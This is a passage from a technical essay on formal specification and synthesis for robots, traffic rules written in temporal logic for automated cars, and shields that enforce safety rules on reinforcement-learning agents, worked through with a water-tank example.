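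A missed detection is harder to notice than the robot stopping. If Waldo is in room 2 and the camera fails to recognise him, s stays false, which the environment assumptions permit. The robot then satisfies its specification by searching forever, and no part of the system reports a problem, because the formulas refer only to the sensor reading.

### Problem sizes and synthesis times

The 2007 paper gives sizes and times for three tasks in a workspace of ten regions.

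| Task | Sensor propositions | States in the automaton | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery robot: listen for crying babies in two regions, then look for an adult in three others | 1 | 41 | 2 seconds |
| Search drone: keep visiting four regions, except where the ambulance already is | 4 | 129 | 11 seconds |
| Ambulance: drive to injured people reported in those four regions | 4 | 282 | 60 seconds |

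The drone and the ambulance each have four sensor propositions. The drone's refer to the position of one ambulance, so at most one can be true at a time, leaving five combinations. The ambulance's refer to calls for help, which can occur in any of 16 combinations. This larger number of combinations probably accounts for much of the difference.

In 2009, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reported that an ordinary desktop computer synthesised an automaton with a few hundred states in a few seconds and one with 50,000 states in about an hour. In the paper's largest example, which has 35 regions, three sensors and three actions, a robot herds dogs with a bone, cats with a piece of yarn and mice with a flute. The regions are encoded as binary numbers, which takes six propositions instead of 35.

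Designers also kept problems small by changing the model. The nursery task naturally calls for two sensor propositions, one for a crying baby and one for an adult. Kress-Gazit and colleagues merged them into a single proposition indicating whether the robot should check on the babies or look for an adult, which saved computation. For the ambulance, they assumed that a call for help ends as soon as the ambulance arrives, because this made the automaton smaller. These simplifications are reasonable for a demonstration, but the second is also an assumption about injured people, and the ambulance's guarantee depends on it. A reader could not tell from the formula alone that the assumption was made to reduce the number of states.

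### When no controller exists

The herding robot had ten rules, and the original set produced no controller. One rule required the robot to start herding a dog when it sensed one, unless it was already herding a cat. Another required the same for a cat, unless the robot was already herding a mouse. A third prohibited herding a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appeared at once, the robot could not obey all three. Adding "or it senses a dog" to the exceptions in the cat rule solved the problem.

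Kress-Gazit and colleagues regard this as an advantage over handwritten code, in which the same conflict might go unnoticed until the robot encountered the animals that triggered it. The advantage is real, but the solver in those papers reported only that no controller existed, and the user had to work out why. This is feasible by hand with ten rules but would be very laborious with a hundred.

In *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*, Raman and Kress-Gazit present a tool for diagnosing specifications that have no controller, which they call unsynthesizable. The tool is part of LTLMoP, an open-source toolkit that translates specifications written in restricted English into LTL. Much like Pnueli, they distinguish two cases. "Always not porch" together with "visit porch" is unsatisfiable, because the robot fails whatever the environment does. "If you are sensing whistle then do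 porch" is satisfiable but unrealizable, because a robot that hears the whistle in the bedroom cannot reach the porch in one step, although it would satisfy the specification if the whistle never blew.

The tool checks the robot's part of the specification and the environment's part separately, as well as smaller components of each, and highlights the sentences responsible. It uses two techniques:

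- A Boolean satisfiability test asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a set of formulas true, which exposes rules that contradict each other.
- A counterstrategy is a winning strategy for the environment. One exists for every unsynthesizable specification, since the GR(1) algorithm always finds a controller if there is one.

Users can also play against the counterstrategy. The computer chooses the sensor readings and the user chooses the robot's moves. The user either runs out of legal moves or can keep moving forever without reaching one of the robot's goals. This can be more convincing than a list of highlighted sentences, because a user who thinks the task is possible gets to try it.

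Their main example is a game of hide-and-seek in a house with six rooms. The robot counts until it hears a whistle, seeks until it finds the other player, hides until that player finds it, and then counts again. It may not hide and count at the same time. The specification is unrealizable, although it looks sensible. The environment can report "target found" while the robot is still counting, and the robot must then start hiding but also go on counting because the whistle has not blown.

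This cannot happen in a real game, since a player who is counting is not looking for anybody. In the paper's description of the scenario, the robot finds the target when seeking, is found when hiding and hears the whistle when counting, but the specification has no formula for any of these conditions. Adding them as environment assumptions would remove the conflict. People omit such facts because they are too obvious to mention, and here the omission was harmless because synthesis failed and the tool could identify the cause.

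The tool also warns the user about some specifications that produce a useless controller, such as those whose environment assumptions contradict each other. It cannot detect a formula that is consistent and realizable but does not express what the user meant. Even published examples contain slips of this sort. One sentence in the hide-and-seek listing excludes "been_found" and "seeking", but the formula printed beside it excludes counting and seeking. In the herding paper, the formula for the mice's meeting point refers to region 36 of a workspace with 35 regions. Both are presumably misprints that people who know the task will read past, but a solver would use the formulas exactly as written.

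Highlighting whole sentences was rather coarse, so Raman and Kress-Gazit (2013), in *Towards minimal explanations of unsynthesizability for high-level robot behaviors*, developed ways to extract a minimal explanation, which contains only what is needed to cause the failure. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by Raman, Lignos and colleagues, presents a system for users who don't want to see formulas. The system accepts commands in natural language and explains, also in natural language, why it cannot carry out a command.

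### A humanoid robot

In the model of a search robot that only drives between rooms, the actions are simple and always succeed. Grasping fails fairly often, so a specification for a robot that grasps objects must also cover what happens after a failure. In *Reactive high-level behavior synthesis for an Atlas humanoid robot*, Maniatopoulos, Schillinger and colleagues (2016) applied synthesis to Atlas, a human-sized robot with legs, arms and hands, mostly for manipulation tasks.

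According to the documentation for *vigir behavior synthesis*, users send a request through the graphical interface of FlexBE, a program for building robot behaviours, instead of writing temporal logic. A compiler called ReSpeC turns the request into an LTL specification, a synthesis tool solves it, and the software builds an executable behaviour from a library of ready-made states. Each state is code for one job, such as moving an arm or opening a hand.

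This arrangement works because engineers had already written the library and described what Atlas can do, which actions depend on which others, and how an action may end. The compiler generates most of the formulas from this description, so the user only has to supply the task. The modelling effort is then spread over many tasks, much as TLPlan's search rules are written once per domain. The guarantee covers the order of the actions and the response to a reported failure, which in this system was to end the execution. Whether Atlas keeps its balance or grasps the object depends on the code inside the states, which the synthesis tool does not examine.

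Part of the description can come from data. Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit, in *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations*, start with skills that a robot already has. Their framework derives propositions from sensor data and encodes the skills in LTL, including unintended outcomes, such as a fork that slips from the gripper and lands on the plate or the floor. If the user's task is infeasible, the framework suggests extra skills that would make it possible. People still have to program the skills and specify the task, and they may add their own propositions, but they no longer have to describe by hand what each skill does.

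### Planning over a short horizon

The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of propositions. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2010) addresses this by dividing one large synthesis problem into many small ones. The idea comes from receding horizon control, in which a controller plans a short distance ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again.

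A robot might have to travel along a corridor with 100 sections and two lanes, where any of the 200 places may contain a crate. If it can go fast or slowly, there are 400 combinations of position and speed and 2²⁰⁰ arrangements of crates, or about 6 × 10⁶² states altogether. If the robot considers only three sections at a time, there are 12 combinations of position and speed and 64 arrangements of crates, or 768 states.

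Planning ahead in small pieces is easy, but in general it gives no guarantee. The robot might avoid the crates in front of it forever without getting to the end, or finish one piece in a position from which the next is impossible. The method therefore needs three more ingredients, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also sets out:

- The designer divides the states into sets W₀ to W_M and orders them by how close they are to the goal, with W₀ containing the states where the robot has reached it. In the corridor, Wᵢ could contain all states with i sections still to go.
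- A map F assigns to each set a nearer set as its short-term target. In the corridor, F could send W₅₀ to W₄₈.
- An invariant Φ, a condition that holds at the start and must remain true throughout, excludes positions from which the robot cannot continue safely. If a fast robot cannot stop within one section, Φ might state that it is never going fast with a crate in the next section of its lane.

The designer then has a short-horizon specification for each set Wᵢ. If the robot starts in Wᵢ with Φ true and the environment satisfies the assumptions, the robot must obey the safety rules, keep Φ true and eventually reach F(Wᵢ). If all these specifications are realizable, the robot can switch from one small controller to the next, because each controller leaves Φ true for its successor and brings the robot into a set nearer W₀. Since there are finitely many sets, the robot must reach W₀. A mission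 with several recurring goals needs an ordering for each goal.

This can save an enormous amount of computation, but the designer has to understand the problem well enough to find a good ordering and a good invariant. If Φ is too weak, it admits states from which a short-horizon specification is unrealizable, such as one where a fast robot is about to hit a crate. If Φ is too strong, the robot may be unable to keep it true. The designer also has to choose the horizon carefully, because a longer one brings back the large state space and a shorter one may leave the robot too little room to manoeuvre. The synthesis tool can check these choices, and a bad invariant normally shows up as an unrealizable specification before the robot moves. An unrealizable specification does not show that the mission is impossible, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the designer may only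 have chosen the pieces badly.

*Decomposing GR(1) Games with Singleton Liveness Guarantees for Efficient Synthesis* (2017) identifies a class of GR(1) specifications that a computer can split up and solve in parallel, with reactive robot motion as one application. More recent research relaxes the 2009 paper's assumption of perfect sensors and complete maps. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) cites methods for uncertain perception, for maps whose labels may be wrong, for teams in which some robots fail, and for large groups of robots. Methods for uncertain perception let a designer include a camera's uncertainty in the specification, but someone then has to estimate how often the camera is wrong.

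## Traffic law rewritten as temporal logic

The designers of the search robots could define a correct mission themselves, but an automated car has to obey rules that legislators wrote for human drivers, often in vague terms. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) turns nine rules for German motorways into formulas that a computer can check against a recorded or planned drive. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) adds five rules for intersections.

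The vagueness of traffic law is meant to let courts decide cases with little evidence. A limit in metres is of little use if nobody measured the gap between the cars. But an automated car records the traffic around it, so Maierhofer and colleagues argue that it can follow exact limits.

They first collect the relevant passages from the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They combine these into a precise sentence in ordinary language, which a lawyer can check. Then they define predicates, which are true-or-false statements about particular vehicles, such as "these two are in the same lane". Finally, they assemble the predicates into a formula that matches the sentence.

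### From the law to a distance

Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO) generally require drivers to keep a gap large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. BGN, a German accident insurer, finds this rule rather unspecific. Maierhofer and colleagues' wording for lawyers requires a car to keep a gap that rules out a collision with any vehicle ahead in its lane, even if one or more of them suddenly stop. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car behind must restore it within a set time, t_c, after the cut-in begins.

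To find the gap, suppose the car ahead is travelling at speed v_L and brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration b_L. It stops after v_L²/(2b_L). The follower, at speed v_F, carries on for its reaction time t and then brakes with deceleration b_F, so it needs v_F·t + v_F²/(2b_F). The gap must be larger than the difference:

d = v_F·t + v_F²/(2b_F) − v_L²/(2b_L)

A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind another at 20 m/s. If both brake at 10 m/s² and the follower has a reaction time of 0.5 s, the follower covers 15 m before it brakes and 45 m while braking, and the car ahead covers 20 m. The follower therefore needs a gap of 15 + 45 − 20 = 40 m.

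This calculation compares only where the cars stop, which is enough if the car ahead brakes at least as hard as the follower. If it brakes at 5 m/s² instead, it needs 40 m to stop, so d falls to 20 m. But with a 20 m gap, the cars would collide after about 2.3 seconds, while both were still moving. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the car ahead can always brake harder than the one behind.

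Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, had already used the theorem prover Isabelle to give terms such as "maintaining safe distance" concrete, verified definitions and to generate monitoring code from them. Such a proof covers the mathematics and the code, but it cannot show that a court would interpret the terms in the same way.

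### Timed operators and the cut-in

LTL can put events in order, but it has no way to state how many seconds lie between them. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) nevertheless uses it for traffic rules. With 25 recorded states per second, an engineer could express "three seconds later" by writing X 75 times, but the formula would then be wrong for any other recording rate. Maierhofer and colleagues use metric temporal logic (MTL), which attaches a time interval I to the operators. They also need operators that look back:

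- G_I φ means that φ holds at every moment within I, counted from now.
- F_I φ means that φ holds at some moment within I.
- O_I φ ("once") means that φ held at some moment within I, counted backwards from now.
- P φ ("previously") means that φ held in the state just before this one.

With the names of the predicates shortened, the distance rule for the automated car (called "ego") and any other vehicle o is:

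G( same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0, t_c]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P ¬cut_in(o, ego) ) → safe_distance(ego, o) )

The part after ¬O is true when a cut-in begins, since o is cutting in now and was not one state earlier. The formula therefore requires a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in the lane, except one that began to cut in during the last t_c seconds. Without the P term, the exception would last until t_c seconds after the manoeuvre ended. With t_c at 3 seconds, a car that took five seconds to change lanes would then exempt its follower for eight seconds.

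Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s starts to cut in 25 m ahead of the follower from the earlier example, whose safe distance is 40 m. The follower reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 5 m/s², half its maximum deceleration. Three seconds after the cut-in starts, the follower is travelling at 17.5 m/s and the gap has shrunk to about 11 m. The safe distance at this speed is only about 4 m, so the follower has restored it in time and satisfies the formula.

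If the follower does nothing, it hits the other car after 2.5 seconds without violating the formula. The exception suspends the entire requirement, so the follower doesn't have to start opening the gap. A lawyer reading the sentence about restoring the safe distance would hardly expect this. A planner that used the formula would need a separate rule against collisions.

Most of the manual effort went into defining the predicates, which make up the labelling function. All nine motorway rules fit into one table, while the predicate definitions take up much more of the paper. Whether a car is cutting in, for example, depends on which lanes it touches, how far it is from the centre of the lane and which way it is pointing.

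### Who made the choices

The law doesn't specify how quickly a driver must react or how long a short gap may last. Courts have ruled on some of these questions. *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a text from the legal publisher Haufe, cites rulings going back to 1969 that a driver is to blame only if the gap was too short for more than a moment. A short gap does not count against the driver if the car in front had just braked suddenly or changed lanes.

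The intersection paper cites court decisions for several of its rules and acknowledges legal support from two members of the Robotics Law Research Center in Würzburg. However, both papers list the numbers in the rules as "user-defined parameters" and give no individual sources for them.

| Question | Answer in the formulas | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Does a cut-in excuse a short gap? | Yes | Courts |
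| For how long? | 3 seconds from its start | Engineers |
| How quickly does the automated car react? | In 0.3 seconds | Engineers |
| How hard can cars brake? | The automated car at 10 m/s², others at 10.5 m/s² | Engineers |
| May a car drive faster than the traffic to its left? | Yes, if that traffic is slow or queuing and the car is only slightly faster | Legislators and legal commentators |
| What is "slightly faster"? | By less than 5.55 m/s | Engineers |
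| Must a car stop at a yellow light? | Yes, unless it would have to brake sharply | Legislators, courts and commentators |
| What is "sharply"? | Harder than 4 m/s² | Engineers |
| How long must a car wait at a stop sign? | 3 seconds | Engineers |

Lawyers and judges mostly decided which exceptions exist, and engineers decided where they begin and end. Some of the numbers may still come from the law. For instance, 5.55 m/s is 20 km/h, which looks like it came from a legal text. The three seconds for a cut-in are at least plausible. An Austrian tribunal, UVS Oberösterreich (2005), held that three seconds of recorded following did not support a suspicion of tailgating, because the car in front might have suddenly changed lanes. But the tribunal was applying Austrian law, and Maierhofer and colleagues do not cite the ruling.

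The required gap depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With both cars at 30 m/s, the engineers' values give a gap of 11 m. The German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading gives 54 m, and Haufe cites a Cologne court that regarded a gap of less than 0.8 seconds (24 m at this speed) as endangering others. An automated car could therefore satisfy the formula while driving much closer than a court would accept from a person. Its engineers would presumably reply that the car reacts faster than a person, an argument that appears in the formula only as the number 0.3. The argument may be good, but it is up to legislators or courts to accept it.

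### What 2,500 drivers did

Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of the nine motorway rules on the highD dataset, which contains drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds. The ninth rule did not apply because it concerns vehicles joining from an access ramp, and the recordings had none.

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
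| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 22.1% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 5.1% |
| Do not drive faster than the traffic to the left | 0.8% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 0.2% |
| Do not stop | 0% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 0% |
| Form an emergency lane in congestion | 0% |
| At least one of these | 63.4% |

The individual rates add up to 65.3 per cent, so at most about 2 per cent of the vehicles broke more than one rule. There was almost no overlap between the drivers who followed too closely and those who drove too fast.

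The 37 per cent of drivers who violate the formula may be dangerous, or the formula may be wrong. Accident research gives some support to the first explanation. According to UDV, the research body of the German insurers, 45 per cent of the motorway accidents with injuries in one analysis were collisions with a vehicle that was moving ahead or waiting. The formula also uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is lenient towards human drivers, and a more realistic value would have increased the number of violations.

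But the formula also forbids behaviour that few people would call tailgating. Under the engineers' values, a driver approaching a lorry at 30 m/s while it travels at 20 m/s needs a gap of 35 m, and breaks the rule by moving out to overtake when the gap is 30 m. Because of the G at the front, a single moment below the required gap is a violation. German courts would ignore such a moment, and Haufe reports that they disagree about whether the gap must have been too short over at least 150 to 200 m, which takes five to seven seconds at 30 m/s.

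Sudden braking causes a similar problem. When the car ahead brakes hard, a follower who had kept exactly the required gap immediately falls below it, because the formula allows for a full reaction time at every moment, even while the follower is already reacting. The courts excuse this case too, but the formula has an exception only for cut-ins. Maierhofer and colleagues do not report how long the violations lasted or what led to them, so we cannot tell how much of the 37 per cent is due to bad driving and how much to a strict formula. Asking lawyers to judge a sample of the recorded drives would have helped.

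The rates of zero are even harder to interpret. Maierhofer and colleagues take them as a sign that the rules do not misjudge vehicles, because none of these situations occurred in the recordings. This is fair but limited evidence, since a car that is never in congestion satisfies the emergency-lane rule automatically, and a badly written version of the rule might also have produced a rate of zero.

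The paper's definition of unnecessary braking mistakenly links "the car is decelerating" to the other conditions with an implication instead of "and". As written, the formula counts a car that isn't decelerating as braking unnecessarily. The monitor must have used a different formula, since 95 per cent of the vehicles passed. Lawyers can check the rules in ordinary language, but errors like this one arise later, when engineers translate the rules into logic.

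For intersections, Maierhofer and colleagues used the inD dataset's drone recordings of two junctions with traffic signs. Almost all drivers gave way when they had to, and about 90 per cent satisfied the stop-sign rule. They point out that the stop-sign result is poor, because most of the vehicles never came to the stop sign. More than a fifth of those that did must have broken the rule. Some rolled slowly over the line, and others stopped on it or just behind it.

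Most of these drivers probably did break the law, but the formula would also flag some careful ones. It requires the car to stand still for three seconds within one metre of the line. A driver who waits 1.5 m short of it, sees that the road is clear and sets off violates the formula.

The recordings had no traffic lights, so Maierhofer and colleagues simulated some, and about 18 per cent of the simulated vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. They also built scenarios by hand for every rule, because some situations might never come up in recorded or simulated traffic. These scenarios test the formulas better than recordings do, because the researchers know in advance which car is in the wrong. The junction rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and they assume that the car has an unobstructed view.

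### When the rules conflict

Unlike a monitor, which only reports violations, a planner has to choose what the car does next, and sometimes every choice breaks a rule. If a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid line, the car must either cross the line or wait indefinitely. A synthesis tool would report such a specification as unrealizable, as it did for the herding robot. That result is useful during design, but it doesn't give a car on the road an action to take.

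Engineers could write every exception into the rules in advance, as Maierhofer and colleagues did for the cut-in. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider this cumbersome and often intractable because there are so many combinations of conflicting rules. The alternative is minimum-violation planning, which searches for the trajectory that breaks the rules least. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) applied it to goals that a car can reach only by temporarily breaking a rule such as "always stay in the right lane".

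In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) give a definition of "least" that they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rule in their system is a function that gives each possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. A speed-limit rule might return the number of seconds spent above the limit. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

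Their simplest example has two rules, one against collisions and one against crossing a double solid line. A car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle. Trajectory a stays in the lane and hits the obstacle, while trajectory b crosses the line and hits nothing. Under the collision rule, trajectory a scores 1 and trajectory b scores 0. Under the line rule, the scores are reversed. If the collision rule has priority, the planner compares the collision scores first and chooses b. It would compare the line scores only if the collision scores were equal, which makes this a lexicographic order.

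Many planners add up weighted scores instead, which is simpler. However, if the weight of a collision is finite, a long enough drive on the wrong side of the line can outweigh it. Halder and colleagues also object that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and are laborious to tune. But under a strict order, the smallest improvement in a higher rule justifies any violation of a lower one, so a car might swerve across two lanes to gain a centimetre of clearance.

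Halder and colleagues' method can reduce this effect. It uses signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of MTL that also measures how far a trajectory is from satisfying or violating a formula. If the required gap is 40 m and the actual gap is 25 m, the value is −15. For a G formula, the usual measure is the worst value over time. The planner rounds each violation to one of a limited number of levels and writes the levels as the binary digits of a single number, with the most important rule first. Suppose there are two rules with four levels each, numbered 0 to 3. A trajectory with level 2 for collisions and 0 for line crossing gets 1000 in binary, or 8. A trajectory with levels 0 and 3 gets 0011, or 3, so the planner prefers it. An ordinary solver can minimise this number, and differences too small to change a level no longer affect the result.

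The order of the rules can have disturbing consequences. In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead in the planner's model of the road, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and the planner calculated that it could not avoid both. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and reduced the speed of the impact. They then split the rule in two and gave collisions for which the car would be at fault a higher priority than collisions caused by others. The planner now stayed in its lane despite the faster impact, because the vehicle there was driving against the traffic and would be at fault.

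Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, rather than engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Some rankings seem uncontroversial. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023), for example, ranks clearance to pedestrians above staying in lane. But there are many rules to rank. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

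The guarantee is also weaker than in synthesis. A rulebook planner looks for the best available outcome, and Censi and colleagues deliberately left out any concept of an infeasible problem. If two rules contradict each other by mistake, the planner therefore reports no error. The car breaks the lower-ranked rule every time, and a person has to notice the mistake from its behaviour.

### Language models as translators

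Writing 200 rules by hand, with all their predicates, would take a long time. In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found no comprehensive formalised set in the literature. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) complain that many traffic rules are still implicit and scattered through the software of automated vehicles. They want developers to state the rules explicitly in one place and use formal methods to ensure compliance. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) presents one such method, which repairs planned trajectories so that they comply with the rules.

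Several groups now use language models for the translation. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to convert rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into MTL. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) divides the task into stages and produces programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft STL formulas for generating dangerous test scenarios. A mistake in these formulas should be less serious than one in a formula that controls a car, since it would mainly spoil a test.

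How accurately language models translate rules into logic also matters for agents that call tools. In traffic law, however, even a perfect translation can lack values that the formula needs. The StVO's sentence about following distance doesn't give a reaction time, so a model that translates it perfectly still has none to put into the formula. The model can leave the value open for an engineer to fill in, or it can supply a plausible number, which a reviewer might easily mistake for part of the law.

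## A shield for a learning agent, worked on a water tank

A robot synthesised from formulas needs them for every part of its task, and writing them for all the traffic rules in one American state would be a large project. A shield needs far fewer formulas because it leaves most of the behaviour to another controller, which can be of any kind, including a neural network that is still learning. The shield checks each output of that controller and changes only those that would break one of a few critical rules.

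### A shield for a traffic light

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed shields for hardware. They argue that a complete specification can be as hard to write as the design itself, whereas the critical properties of a system tend to be few and fairly easy to state. Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. It may respond to car sensors, pedestrians' buttons and even the weather, which could make it too complex to verify. The shield has to enforce only three rules:

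- The two roads never have a green light together.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- The green light never passes from one road to the other without both lights being red in between.

The synthesis tool takes these rules as a safety automaton, which enters an error state as soon as the signals break a rule. Solving a safety game on this automaton produces the shield. In this example, synthesis took a fraction of a second.

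A circuit that always showed red to both roads would obey all three rules, so Bloem and colleagues also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only if necessary and as little as possible. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller turns the highway's light green as well. The shield can turn one light or both back to red, but it cannot tell which light was meant to be green, and the answer affects which outputs are legal next. It therefore tracks both possibilities until a later output rules one out. After a violation, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most k steps. If a second violation occurs during that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations from the controller's output.

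Bloem and colleagues tested the shield on a controller with two deliberate bugs. The first switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car left the crossing at a rare moment. The shield kept both lights red for one step, after which the highway's green light was legal and the shield allowed it. The second bug left the farm road's light green when an emergency vehicle approached, and the shield turned it red.

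They also built shields for the AMBA bus arbiter, whose full specification had been so hard to write. A shield for three of its properties took 0.1 seconds to build, but one for four took 242 seconds, and for three of the nine sets of properties they tried, they got no shield within an hour. Bloem and colleagues don't expect this to matter in practice because sets of critical properties are usually small. In one test, the shield blocked a data transfer that a faulty arbiter had started too early. The arbiter wasn't notified, so it waited for the blocked transfer to finish before starting another.

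The traffic-light rules require no model of the traffic because they refer only to the signals, and the shield can always turn both lights red. Most physical systems have no action that is safe in every situation, so their shields need some information about what will happen next.

### The tank and its two hand-written parts

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues attached shields to reinforcement learning agents. An agent that learns about floods only from penalties has to cause some floods first. A shield can prevent floods both during and after training.

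Their running example is a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level in a way that the designers do not know. Every second, the agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed, and it tries to learn which levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear on the valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds. The specification joins four formulas with "and":

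| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry |
| G(level < 100) | The tank never overflows |
| G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | A valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds |
| G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | A valve that has just opened stays open for two more seconds |

The other hand-written part describes the water. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out in either case. Alshiekh and colleagues call this description an abstraction of the tank. It contains only which levels can follow which, with no probabilities or information about heating. It has to be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real tank can do, although it may also allow things the real tank never does.

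The abstraction also needs a labelling function, which maps each state of the real tank to a water level. The tank is an easy case because a gauge can do this.

### From two automata to a shield

The synthesis then runs as follows.

1. A program translates the specification into a safety automaton. To check the rules about the valve, the automaton has to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it changed one second ago, two seconds ago or earlier. That makes six combinations.
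2. The abstraction is an automaton too. It reads the same levels and valve settings, and it enters an error state of its own if the water does something that the model rules out, such as rising by three litres in a second.
3. The program combines the two automata into a game. Each game state is a pair, with one state from each automaton. At each step, the environment picks the next observation and the system picks a valve setting. The system loses if the specification's automaton reaches its error state while the abstraction still holds.
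4. The solver computes the winning region with the deletion procedure that worked for the overheating motor.

The game for the tank has 602 states. Alshiekh and colleagues don't break this number down, but it fits six valve combinations times 100 levels, plus one state for all violations and another for all departures from the abstraction.

The solver allows for every flow that the abstraction permits, so the worst cases determine the limits. The following table shows the level in litres when the valve has just become free to change.

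| Decision and worst-case flow | At the decision | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open at 93, inflow 2, outflow 0 | 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| Open at 94, inflow 2, outflow 0 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 (too high) |
| Close at 4, inflow 0, outflow 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Close at 3, inflow 0, outflow 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (dry) |

Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres. Opening is therefore safe only if the current level L satisfies L + 6 < 100, so the highest safe whole-number level is 93. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the tank can lose 3 × 1 = 3 litres. Closing is safe only if L − 3 > 0, so the lowest safe whole-number level is 4. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres or closing it below 4.

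The same arithmetic gives the levels at which the shield must force a change. A closed valve must open at 1 litre, because another second could empty the tank, and an open valve must close at 98. Between those levels, the agent may open or close the valve freely, as long as it keeps each setting for three seconds.

Some game states are already lost before any violation occurs. If the level is 96 litres one second after the valve opened, the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and full inflow would bring the level to 100 in that time. The shield can also forbid an action that would have been harmless. Closing the valve at 3 litres would do no damage if the outflow happened to stop, but the abstraction does not guarantee that it will.

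### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A pre-shield, which they call preemptive, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield, which they call post-posed, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. (The abstract of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* in the proceedings of the 2018 AAAI conference mentions only the post-shield.) Let W be the winning region and δ(g, l, a) the game state that follows state g after observation l and action a. Then:

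- The pre-shield offers the set of all actions a for which δ(g, l, a) is in W.
- The post-shield executes the agent's action a if δ(g, l, a) is in W. Otherwise it executes some fixed action a′ for which δ(g, l, a′) is in W.

For example, when the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, the pre-shield offers the agent only "closed". The post-shield lets the agent choose "open" but keeps the valve closed.

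A post-shield can protect an agent that has finished training and cannot be changed, and the agent doesn't have to know about it. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide how it should learn from an action the shield blocked. Suppose the agent chose "open" at 95 litres and the shield kept the valve closed. The designer can penalise "open" or give it the reward that "closed" earned. Penalties don't guarantee that the agent will stop choosing unsafe actions. With the second option, the agent has no reason to stop, because the shield prevents the bad consequences of those actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

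In their 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield executed. They consider post-shields generally easier to attach but warn that a naive one can slow learning. Pre-shields are simple to use with several common learning algorithms that have versions accepting a list of forbidden actions, but they can be difficult to integrate with other algorithms.

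The agent can also give a post-shield a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. This keeps the executed action closer to the agent's first choice and lets the agent learn from several actions at once. For example, if the agent ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can update its estimates for those three and for the safe action that replaced them.

### What Alshiekh and colleagues prove

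The shield is correct because play starts in the winning region and, for every observation, at least one action keeps it there. The shield therefore always has an action available, and the agent cannot violate the specification as long as the abstraction holds, no matter how badly it has learned.

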